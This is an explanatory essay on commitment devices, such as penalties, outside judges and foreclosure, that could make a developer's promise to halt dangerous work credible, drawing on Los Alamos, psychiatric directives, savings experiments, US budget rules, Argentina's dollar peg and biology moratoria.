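# Ulysses contracts, sunset clauses and outside triggers: ways to make a promise to halt hazardous development credible

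## Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A commitment device is an arrangement that prevents or discourages a later change of course. Savers use one when they lock money away until Christmas, and electorates use one when they give an independent central bank control of interest rates. Similar arrangements are meant to hold the developer of a dangerous technology to a promise to stop if the danger grows too large or the reason for the work disappears. The developer can publish a limit on itself, accept a permission that expires, give an outside body the power to order a halt, or leave money with a third party and forfeit it by continuing. AI is the main current case, since companies that train the most capable models have at various times promised to pause, or to add safeguards, once a model becomes dangerous enough.

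The atomic bomb is an older case. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939 and moved in January 1944 to Los Alamos, the main laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that fear of a German bomb was his only reason (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Nuclear Museum). In October 1944 James Chadwick, who headed the British team, told him that according to intelligence the Germans were not working on one. Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The intelligence was correct. Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, and by November 1944 the head of the Allied mission investigating German bomb work had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get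 one soon.

The project had no rule for stopping, and it tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Many of the scientists had joined for the same reason as Rotblat. Four decades later, *Rotblat Account* listed the reasons they gave for staying. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of their colleagues were content to let somebody else decide. His own departure could not prompt them to reconsider, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to give the reason. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

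### Temptation and doubt

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it looks best to an actor today but will no longer look best to the same actor when the time comes to carry it out. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) gave an early formal treatment. It models a person who spreads consumption over time and gives each future date t a weight, λ(t − τ), that depends on its distance from the present moment τ. As the present moves forward, the weight on each date changes. Strotz proved that the person will still choose the original plan on every later day only if the weights have the form k^(t − τ), so that each further unit of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. With any other weights, the person will generally abandon the plan, even if every expectation behind it has come true.

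Suppose a developer gives full weight to the present and half weight to everything later. Halting on a certain day will bring a loss of 10 that day and a gain of 16 a year later. Well in advance, the developer halves both figures, to 5 and 8, and plans to halt. On the day itself, only the gain is halved, so the developer compares a loss of 10 with a gain of 8 and abandons the plan, even though it has learned nothing new.

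Los Alamos fits this pattern only in part. Curiosity and career worries look like temptation, but the argument about Japan was new and may have been a good one. Some people had never shared Rotblat's purpose. By Rotblat's account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat never claimed to have the exact words, and in the 1989 interview he remembered the phrase as "one purpose". If Groves and Rotblat had both promised to stop once Germany was out of the race, their promises would have sounded the same.

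A promise to stop has two separate problems. The actor may give in to temptation when it is time to stop, and other people may doubt the promise even if the actor would keep it. A private resolution can deal with the temptation, but only something visible to outsiders can reduce their doubt.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) analyzes how negotiators gain by giving up their own freedom of choice. Most of the essay concerns threats and firm offers, but a short part deals with promises, which people need whenever an agreement leaves one side an incentive to cheat. Schelling's extreme case is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. Both men want the prisoner to promise silence, but they may find no way to make the promise binding. Companies can bind themselves more easily because the law gives them a "right" to be sued. Without it, lenders and customers would have no grounds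 to rely on a company's word.

### Ulysses and the five parts of a device

Strotz opened his paper with lines from Homer's *Odyssey*, and writers in the field have used the story ever since. Odysseus, or Ulysses to the Romans, must sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. The goddess Circe tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have the men tie him to the mast. If he begs them to let him go, they are to tie him tighter. When the song begins he does beg, but two of the men add more rope, and the crew unties him only when the island is out of hearing. The philosopher Jon Elster used the episode to illustrate self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, though he later had doubts about applying it to politics. A Ulysses contract is a commitment device by which a person or institution binds itself in advance, expecting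 to want release later.

Any such device has five parts, and Los Alamos lacked nearly all of them.

| Part | What it settles | On Ulysses' ship | At Los Alamos, late 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event or finding sets the device off | Ulysses asks the crew to untie him | None: no consequence followed from the end of the German threat |
| Judge | Who decides that the trigger has occurred | The crew, who cannot hear the song | Nobody, and few people saw the intelligence |
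| Default | What happens if nobody acts | He stays tied and the ship passes the island | The work continues |
| Cost of escape | What it takes to get out of the commitment | More than he has: he cannot free himself, and begging brings more rope | Nothing, since the project had promised nothing |
| Power to amend | Who may change the terms, and when | Nobody, until the song is out of hearing | The project's leaders, at any time |

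For a developer, the trigger is whatever requires a halt. The developer could escape the promise by, for example, amending it, waiving it, reinterpreting its terms to suit itself, or replacing the people who enforce it.

Ulysses' men have wax in their ears, so he has to plead by nodding with his brows because, as the Dickinson College Commentaries point out, his hands are tied. The trigger is therefore something that the men, who act as judges, can see for themselves. The wax also protects them from the temptation. Ulysses explains the terms to the whole crew beforehand, so nobody has to guess what he would have wanted. Circe has also told him not to arm himself against Scylla, the six-headed monster further along the route, but he has made no arrangement to hold himself to that order. He forgets it, puts on his armour, and takes up position on the foredeck with two spears.

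Whoever decides whether to release a developer from its promise has the most difficult job. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the man at the mast is also their captain and is giving them an order. Verbeek (2007) argues in *Rational Self-Commitment* that binding makes sense when a person has grounds to distrust his own later judgment, and not merely because his preferences will change. An eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive, but notices what happens to older boys, has no reason to swear to avoid girls for life, because at sixteen he will be a better judge of what is good for him. A developer that learns the hazard is smaller than it had feared resembles the boy, while one that learns how much money a halt would cost resembles Ulysses, but both will ask for release and are likely to use the same words.

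### When a commitment holds

Strotz saw two ways to precommit: a person can act irrevocably, or can contrive a penalty for a later self that misbehaves. For penalties there is a simple test. Let B be the actor's gain from carrying on after the trigger, F the penalty for doing so, and p the chance that somebody actually imposes the penalty. An actor that weighs its expected loss against its gain will stop if

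pF > B.

If carrying on is worth 30 and the chance of enforcement is 0.5, the penalty must exceed 60. If the chance falls to 0.2, the penalty must exceed 150.

Schelling's best-known example narrowly satisfies the condition. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would leave him a gain of less than $4,000 and cost him $5,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. This assumes that the buyer would certainly have to pay the forfeit. If the chance of that drops below 0.8, paying slightly more than $16,000 becomes better for him, on average, than losing the house.

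Schelling also described how the buyer might become less likely to pay the penalty, since the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Such a contract moves the negotiation to the third party, who the buyer hopes will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. Release would be more expensive if the buyer bet with many people, or with a counterparty whose business depends entirely on a reputation for never renegotiating. The penalty is also limited, because a contractor without assets cannot pay damages.

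The wording of the trigger matters for the same reason. Schelling argued that if the parties have not defined a limit objectively, they will both find it convenient on the day of decision to conclude that nobody has crossed it. He recommended leaving as little room as possible for discretion and tying the consequence to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon instead of using it. By that standard, a promise to halt when a model reaches a stated score on a stated test is more credible than a promise to halt when the risk becomes unacceptable. The score is a less accurate trigger, though, because it is only a proxy for danger.

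The condition also implies that a penalty can be large enough to make a developer stop but too small to convince outsiders that it will. If carrying on is worth B = 30 to the developer and it has a p = 0.5 chance of losing a penalty of 70, its expected loss from carrying on is 35, so it will stop. But an outsider who suspects that carrying on is worth 50 to the developer won't believe the promise. To convince that outsider, the developer needs a penalty above 100, even though a penalty above 60 is enough to make it stop.

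### The price of binding

Strotz sought to explain why people do not precommit more often. He thought they are willing to give something up to keep their options open because they do not know what they will want or what opportunities they will have. But he also gave an example of binding himself at a cost. He took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest he lost by doing so.

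The main drawback of a promise to halt is the false trigger, meaning a halt when no danger justified it. A device is worth adopting if the chance of a justified halt times the harm averted exceeds the chance of a false trigger times the loss from a needless halt. Suppose a device has a 0.1 chance of stopping work that would have done harm of 100, and a 0.3 chance of stopping harmless work at a loss of 20. It averts an expected harm of 10 for an expected loss of 6, so it is worth having even though three out of four halts would be mistakes. If the loss from a needless halt is instead 40, perhaps because a competitor uses the time to take the lead, the expected loss rises to 12 and the device is no longer worth having.

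This comparison leaves out two things. First, the device averts harm only if the developer would otherwise have carried on. A developer that would stop anyway gains no safety by binding itself, though it may gain credibility. Second, the harm may fall mostly on other people, while the developer bears the losses from a needless halt. A developer that counts only its own losses can therefore reasonably turn down a device that everyone else would want it to accept.

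This calculation is also in tension with the condition pF > B. Rigid triggers and judges without discretion raise the chance of enforcement, but also the chance of a false trigger, because nobody has the authority to declare an alarm mistaken.

### Raising the price or removing the option

Strotz's choice between a penalty and an irrevocable act reappears, with much higher stakes, in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Patell and Guest consider a scenario in which the United States might acquire AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of rival countries. They ask how it could convince those countries that it would hold back, so that they do not attack first. They distinguish costly signals, which convey information or change incentives through costs, from foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of taking the dangerous action.

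Of the four kinds of costly signal, only two affect the condition pF > B. "Tying hands" means arranging a cost that the actor bears only if it breaks its word, as when a government stakes its reputation on a public promise. "Reducible costs" are costs that the actor bears up front and recovers by keeping its word, as when it places assets in escrow with a third party until it meets the conditions for release. Both increase F. The actor bears sunk costs now and installment costs later, whether or not it keeps its promise, so neither changes its incentive to continue development. These costs can at best reveal something about the actor's motives, and Patell and Guest argue that they don't do so in this setting, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one and would willingly bear the same costs.

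Even the useful signals face two difficulties, which Patell and Guest call the power shift and the type shift. The power shift is that the actor grows from weak to strong between making the promise and having to keep it. A penalty of 70 deters an actor from a gain of 30, but it is far too small if success has raised the gain to 300. The type shift is that the people in charge may be replaced or come to want different things, so evidence of good intentions today is a poor guide to later intentions. A company that promises to halt is an easier case than a state with overwhelming power, since courts still have power over it. But it too will gain most from continuing when its technology works best, and its executives and directors will change.

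Foreclosure removes the option to break a promise, so neither side has to estimate the other's gain from cheating or its fear of punishment. This is also what Elster meant by binding oneself. On his definition, as Verbeek sets it out, a person acts now so that fewer options remain later. Schelling gives the example of two countries that want to keep an island out of military use and may have to destroy its usefulness to do so.

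For AI, the equivalent would be a system that lacks the dangerous capability or reliably refuses to use it. Patell and Guest point out that developers do not know how to make refusals fully reliable, and that an outsider would have to verify both that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. Even a system without any obviously threatening ability could contribute to research that produces a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to suffice in the near term and suggest combining several, which may be enough when rivals are unsure what the United States can do or wants to do. Foreclosure is also the hardest form of binding to recover from after a false alarm. A developer that has forfeited a bond can go back to work the next day, but one that has truly given up the option cannot, even if everyone later agrees that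 the alarm was false.

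## Ulysses contracts among patients, savers and governments

### Patients who bind themselves to treatment

During a manic or psychotic episode, people often refuse treatment they would want if they were well. Someone who has been through this can write a self-binding directive, consenting in advance to compulsory admission and treatment and instructing clinicians to overrule a later refusal. Psychiatrists and lawyers have debated these documents since the 1970s, often calling them Ulysses contracts. The Netherlands has provided for them in law since 2008 and is one of very few countries to do so, as van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The current rules are in the Dutch compulsory mental health law, the Wvggz, which took effect in January 2020.

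A draft on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's public consultation site, gives the text of those rules with proposed changes. The patient must be at least sixteen and able to weigh his or her own interests, and an independent doctor must confirm this. Patient and clinician then write down the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the treatment that may follow, how long it may last and when it must end. They also set an expiry date for the directive and name the relatives to contact. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director all sign. The patient may withdraw the directive at any time, but only by going through the same steps, including the doctor's confirmation. In practice, this means patients can cancel it while they are well but not during a crisis.

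A clinician who believes that the trigger has been met still needs a court's permission. Under the ordinary Dutch procedure, an independent psychiatrist examines the patient, the public prosecutor petitions a civil judge, and the judge decides whether there is a disorder, a risk of harm and no milder remedy (Nauta and Meynen, 2025, *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*). This protects patients against relatives or doctors who might misuse the directive, but it is slow. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) compared three countries and found that enforcing a directive can take four weeks or more, while an episode can develop within days. One nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues of a case in which everybody, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorisation did not come within three days, as it should have.

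Ministerie van VWS, the Dutch health ministry, reports in *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024) that courts granted only about three authorisations a month on the basis of a directive, or roughly one in 430 of the 15,655 they granted that year. Mayors issued another 8,672 emergency orders, which need no directive but require an immediate threat of serious harm. Directives are meant to bring help before such a threat arises. The draft on Internetconsultatie.nl would let the clinician begin treatment as soon as the prosecutor files the petition, without waiting for the judge.

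Delay is only part of the explanation. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert, and heard that many clinicians did not know the instrument existed or thought it too much work. Recognising the trigger was also difficult. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to tell where normal excitement ended and hypomania began. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to report a relapse, but staff said they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. In another case, a patient's directive asked for medication immediately, but the outpatient team did not tell the ward about it until she had been there for a week.

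### The earlier self and the later one

Ulysses contracts are popular among patients. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to about 20,000 people on its mailing list. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea and 10% disagreed. Of the 565 people whose written explanations the researchers could use, 82% were in favour. Nearly nine in ten of these supporters explained their view by saying that illness distorts their thinking.

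The percentages are a poor guide to what patients in general believe, because fewer than 6% of the people on the list completed a questionnaire and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The reasons respondents gave are more informative, because about a third of them had been formally detained (36% of supporters and 25% of opponents). The experience had evidently not turned these respondents against compulsion, though people embittered by it may have left the charity's list or ignored the email.

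Critics object that the person who signed has no authority over the person who now refuses. Some argue that severe illness changes people so much that the signatory and the patient are not the same self in the sense that matters for consent. Others accept that they are the same but argue that people are entitled to change their minds, so their earlier consent no longer holds. Some respondents to the British survey held similar views. One said, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another wrote that mania made life happy and productive and that only depression was destructive.

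The usual reply appeals to decision-making capacity, which Scholten and colleagues describe as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own values and preferences. On this view, the earlier decision takes precedence because the patient was able to decide then and is not now. This partly concedes the critics' point, since a patient who can still weigh the options keeps the right to refuse treatment, whatever the directive provides.

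That concession causes a practical problem, because a directive is most useful at the first signs of an episode, when the patient may still have capacity. Some scholars have therefore proposed ignoring capacity altogether, using risk as the test instead, or treating capacity as a matter of degree. Gergel and colleagues think the problem is smaller than it looks, because most of their respondents described a distinct shift in their thinking and only a dozen worried about establishing that capacity had been lost. The Dutch interviews weaken this point. Patients, relatives and staff disagreed about whether the shift had begun, since it is harder to recognize at the time than to remember afterwards.

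The capacity argument does not apply to companies or legislatures. A board that wants to abandon a promise to halt is not ill, and no independent doctor can certify that its reasons are symptoms of illness. Anyone who holds the board to its earlier decision needs another reason to trust that decision over the later one.

### Savers and smokers

Healthy adults also sign contracts that restrict them, and three field experiments in the Philippines measured how many do so and whether it helps. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank to design a savings account called SEED. Clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so its only advantage was the restriction. Exceptions were few and required paperwork, such as a hospital bill for a medical emergency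 or a death certificate for a death in the family.

The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of the bank and offered the account to 710 chosen at random, of whom 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. The first group includes people who turned the account down, so the difference does not merely reflect the thrift of those who signed up. Women whose survey answers showed the pattern Strotz described, impatience about the present combined with patience about the future, were more likely to accept and seem to have known that they would be tempted.

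SEED made early withdrawal difficult. The CARES contract, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, left smokers free to smoke but made them forfeit money if they did. They paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed.

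Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed. But smokers who received it, whether or not they signed, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, when no money was at stake. If the offer affected only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11), a large effect for a treatment that costs its provider little.

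Even so, 66% of signatories still failed, according to *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials. J-PAL also points out that collectors visited some clients frequently to pick up deposits, and nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits and how much from the money. The published article discloses that Karlan was president of a company selling commitment contracts online and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board. Random assignment and urine tests make it unlikely that these interests affected the main result.

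Anett John's experiment, *When Commitment Fails*, is the most discouraging of the three. Her contract required savers to make regular deposits and to choose their own penalty for missing them. According to a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, 27% of people accepted this contract, while 42% of another group accepted an account that only restricted withdrawals. Average bank savings rose considerably among people offered the deposit contract. But 55% of the clients who accepted it broke it and paid the penalty, and many of them would have been better off refusing it.

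John's data suggest that these clients set the penalty too low. Suppose that skipping a deposit is worth 100 pesos to a client in an ordinary week and 400 in a bad one. A client who remembers only the ordinary weeks may think a penalty of 150 is enough. It will work until the first bad week, when the client will skip the deposit and lose the 150. John found that people whose answers showed more awareness of their self-control problems were less likely to sign, and less likely to fail. The clients who failed were those who knew they had a weakness but underestimated it.

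A developer that sets the penalty for breaking its own promise may also set it too low. John's savers did so by mistake, even though they had every reason to choose a sufficient penalty. A company might do it on purpose, because a small penalty earns some public credit and costs little to pay.

### Rules that bind other people

Savers and smokers bind themselves and bear the consequences. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster doubted that either was true of politics. His earlier work had treated constitutions as a way for societies to protect themselves against their own future passions. He now accepted, with some reservations, the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. A majority that writes a constitution may be restraining its opponents, or people not yet born, while leaving itself free to do what it already wanted.

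Elster also doubted whether a society can bind itself even if it wants to. Ulysses had a crew to keep him tied, and an individual can hand money to a bank or keys to a friend, but a nation has little outside itself that can hold it to a promise, apart from international bodies with some power of enforcement. Anyone else who might enforce the promise belongs to the society that wants to be released from it.

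The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), where he considered bills of rights that courts enforce against elected legislatures. Defenders of these bills often describe them as a people's precommitment. Waldron compared two people who each give keys to a friend. One hands over his car keys before he starts drinking at a party. The other is torn about religion and, in a moment of conviction, gives up the key to her theological library so that reading cannot revive her doubts. If she later asks for the key, she is sober and has reached a different view of the same question, so a friend who refuses takes one side in an argument she is still having with herself.

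Waldron thought political disputes about rights usually resemble the second case. Citizens disagreed in good faith when they adopted the rule, and they will disagree in good faith when a court applies it. Anyone who calls the earlier majority sober and the later one drunk is assuming that the earlier majority was right, which is the point in dispute. Unlike the ropes that held Ulysses, judges also have to interpret the rule, and they often disagree about it, so the precommitment transfers the decision to another group of people who vote.

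A promise to halt dangerous work raises much the same problem, because some people who ask to be released from it do so out of sincere disagreement, not temptation. A rule that also binds them needs a stronger defence than the story of Ulysses. The strongest is probably that the people deciding whether to halt would gain from continuing while others bear the risk, so even their sincere judgments are likely to favour continuing. This conflict of interest would justify an outside judge even if nobody had promised anything.

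### Automatic budget cuts in the United States

Budgets are a good test of these doubts, because legislatures set limits for themselves and anyone can check later whether they kept to them. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 gave Congress a series of falling deficit targets, starting at about $172 billion for fiscal 1986 and reaching zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than a set margin, $10 billion in most years, automatic cuts known as a sequester would remove the excess. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, though Social Security and several programmes for the poor were exempt. The cuts were meant to be so unpleasant to both parties that they would negotiate a better budget first.

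Congress had to choose someone to trigger the cuts. Two budget offices, one serving the president and one serving Congress, would prepare forecasts and send them to the Comptroller General, the head of the government's audit office. The Comptroller General would determine the size of the cuts, and the president then had to order exactly those cuts. The Comptroller General looked like a good choice because the audit office had a reputation for independence.

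In *Bowsher v. Synar* (July 1986), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this was unconstitutional. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for certain causes, such as neglect of duty, and the majority held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Justice White, dissenting, thought the removal power had no practical importance, and Congress had never used it. The Court was concerned with the separation of powers, not the credibility of budget rules, but it is useful to ask who can dismiss the judge in any commitment device.

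Under the Act, Congress would vote on the cuts itself if the courts rejected the Comptroller General's role. Congress did vote on the first round, of $11.7 billion, but a trigger that needs a new vote is no longer automatic. In 1987 Congress gave the Comptroller General's role to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's own budget office, and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

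Another weakness was that the trigger, though a number, as Schelling would have advised, was a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year. Optimistic assumptions about growth could bring the forecast below the target, and the law required no cuts if the actual deficit turned out larger. Congress also used accounting tricks. In 1989 it moved a military payday from the beginning of one fiscal year to the end of the previous one, which improved the forecast without saving any money. By the autumn of 1990 such tricks were not enough, and the law required cuts of more than $80 billion. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the targets instead. The deficit was supposed to reach zero in 1993, but it was $255 billion that year.

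The 1990 agreement introduced a different kind of rule, called pay-as-you-go, which required that new tax and benefit laws, taken together, not add to the deficit. It did not limit the deficit itself, which depends partly on recessions that legislators don't control. The Congressional Research Service found in *The Statutory PAYGO Process for Budget Enforcement* (2009) that OMB certified compliance in every year up to 2002. In some of those years, compliance depended on emergency exemptions or on clauses telling scorekeepers to leave out costs. The amounts excluded sometimes exceeded $100 billion for a single year.

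Congress revived the rule in 2010. OMB now keeps two scorecards, which spread the estimated cost of new laws over five and ten years. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when a session of Congress ends, the president must order cuts large enough to offset it. No president had ordered such cuts as of September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), which totals the costs left off the scorecards or removed from them.

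| Escape route, 2010–2025 | Five-year scorecard | Ten-year scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions in the 2010 Act for existing policies | $0.40 trillion | $0.36 trillion |
| Costs that Congress designated as emergencies | $2.09 trillion | $2.04 trillion |
| Clauses in later laws that kept their costs off the scorecards | $4.70 trillion | $7.83 trillion |
| Laws that reset the balances to zero | $4.88 trillion | $6.85 trillion |
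| Total | $12.07 trillion | $17.07 trillion |

Altogether, 82 measures kept some or all of their effects off the scorecards, and five laws wiped existing balances. The largest reset came in November 2025, when a clause in a government funding act set both balances to zero. Congress had passed a large tax and spending law earlier that year, and OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) records that the session's legislation left a debit of $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard. In *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, estimates that the cuts would have come to at most $200 billion without the reset. The total is limited because Social Security and Medicaid are exempt and the law limits the cut to Medicare to 4%.

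In the same report, OMB disputed the measurement, arguing that the tax law saved $1.4 trillion over the budget window because the proper baseline was a future in which expiring tax cuts continued. The scorecards did not use that baseline. If the law had let the administration choose the baseline, the trigger would have been far less likely to go off, and nobody would have needed a waiver.

A Senate majority that breaks the pay-as-you-go rule usually can't waive it alone. Large tax bills usually pass under a special procedure that needs only a simple majority, but the rules of that procedure keep pay-as-you-go waivers out of them. The waiver has to go in a separate bill, which normally needs 60 votes, so the minority party could block it and enforce the penalty. It has not wanted to, because the cuts would fall on Medicare and farm support and voters might blame both parties.

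The rule may still have done some good. In *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget credits it with keeping many costly bills from ever coming up for consideration, an effect that a list of waivers could not show. Automatic cuts have taken effect under a separate sequester on benefit programmes, which has applied every year since fiscal 2013 and which Congress has extended to 2033, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033*. These cuts are much smaller, at about 2% for Medicare, and Congress has a reason to keep extending them because each extension counts as a saving that can pay for something else.

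### Argentina's peg to the dollar

Argentina made a monetary promise that was much harder to waive. Prices rose by more than 2,000% in 1990, and few people believed the government's promise to stop printing money. The Convertibility Law of April 1991 obliged the central bank to sell dollars at a fixed rate, which from 1992 was one peso to the dollar, and to hold reserves to back the currency it issued. Economists generally call this a currency board, although a strict one would not have let the government's own dollar bonds count toward the reserves. Inflation had fallen below 5% by 1994.

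Legally, the peg was as easy to escape as the American commitment, because an ordinary act of Congress could end it. But anybody with pesos could test the promise on any day by asking for dollars, so the government could not break it unnoticed. Leaving also became more damaging as people came to rely on the peg. Households and firms borrowed in dollars while earning pesos, and by 2001 most bank deposits and loans were in dollars. A devaluation would ruin many borrowers and the banks that had lent to them. The threat of that damage took the place of a bond that the government would forfeit if it broke its promise.

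The peg survived a banking panic in 1995, when Mexico's devaluation frightened investors away from the region. The pressure was worse after 1998, because the strong dollar and the fall of Brazil's currency in January 1999 left Argentine exporters unable to compete. The country fell into a long recession, and unemployment passed 18% in 2001. The government could neither devalue nor print money. Raising interest rates to defend the peg or cutting spending to reassure lenders only deepened the slump.

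On 1 December 2001 Argentina's government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week to stop a run on the banks. Dozens of people died in the protests that followed, the president resigned, and his successor suspended payment on the foreign debt. Congress ended the peso's peg to the dollar in January 2002. The peso lost about 70% of its value by the middle of the year, output fell by about 11% in 2002, and more than half the population was living in poverty by October. The government converted dollar loans into pesos at one to the dollar and dollar deposits at 1.40. A dollar soon cost more than three pesos, so depositors paid for much of the relief to borrowers.

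Argentina thus kept its promise for a decade for the same reason that breaking it was so destructive. The peg had worked very well against hyperinflation, but by 1999 the country's problem was a recession, and the law required the peg in either case. In a 2004 review, the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office concluded that the Fund had supported Argentina's weak policies for too long. Leaving the peg earlier would probably have been cheaper, but it would have been difficult to prepare, because savers who heard of the plan would have rushed to change their pesos into dollars first.

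## Moratoria and limits in biological research

Argentina's law contained no plan for leaving the peg, but biologists who halt their own work have usually stated in advance what would let them start again. Their four best-known halts also help test the suspicion that a limit is easy to keep while nobody can reach it and comes under pressure once somebody can.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined DNA from different sources and copied it inside *E. coli*. This bacterium lives in the human gut, where it can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off his own experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents.

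The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, *Science*, July 1974), asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria an ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. An international meeting early the next year would review progress. The signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

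The recombinant DNA experiments were within reach, and several groups were already planning such work. Cohen and Boyer both signed, so the signers were restricting themselves as well as others, whereas Elster suspected that people in politics bind only others. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed and as the first in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* identifies one earlier case of such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

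The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and reporters. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the estimated hazard, including secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The moratorium had lasted seven months. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines, with four levels of laboratory containment and a ban on a few kinds of experiment. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money.

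The NIH began loosening its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Better knowledge of the risks explains much of this. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. But the moratorium had ended before this evidence existed. By the time of Asilomar, scientists had learned little more about the hazard, though they had thought of ways to contain it.

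The best-known breach came after the moratorium, when the technique had become valuable. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Early in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again. The NIH later certified the plasmid, so the breach probably endangered nobody, but it shows how soon competition began to weaken compliance with the rules.

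### The H5N1 pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. That December the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish the main conclusions without the details that would help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

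On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), it covered research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier acknowledged he and his colleagues were worried that a government might stop the research. Because the pause was voluntary, the decision to restart remained with the researchers.

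The stated purpose of the pause was to gain time to explain the benefits of the work and the precautions in place. Nobody specified a finding that would end the research permanently. After the 60 days, the researchers extended the pause so that governments could review safety conditions. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

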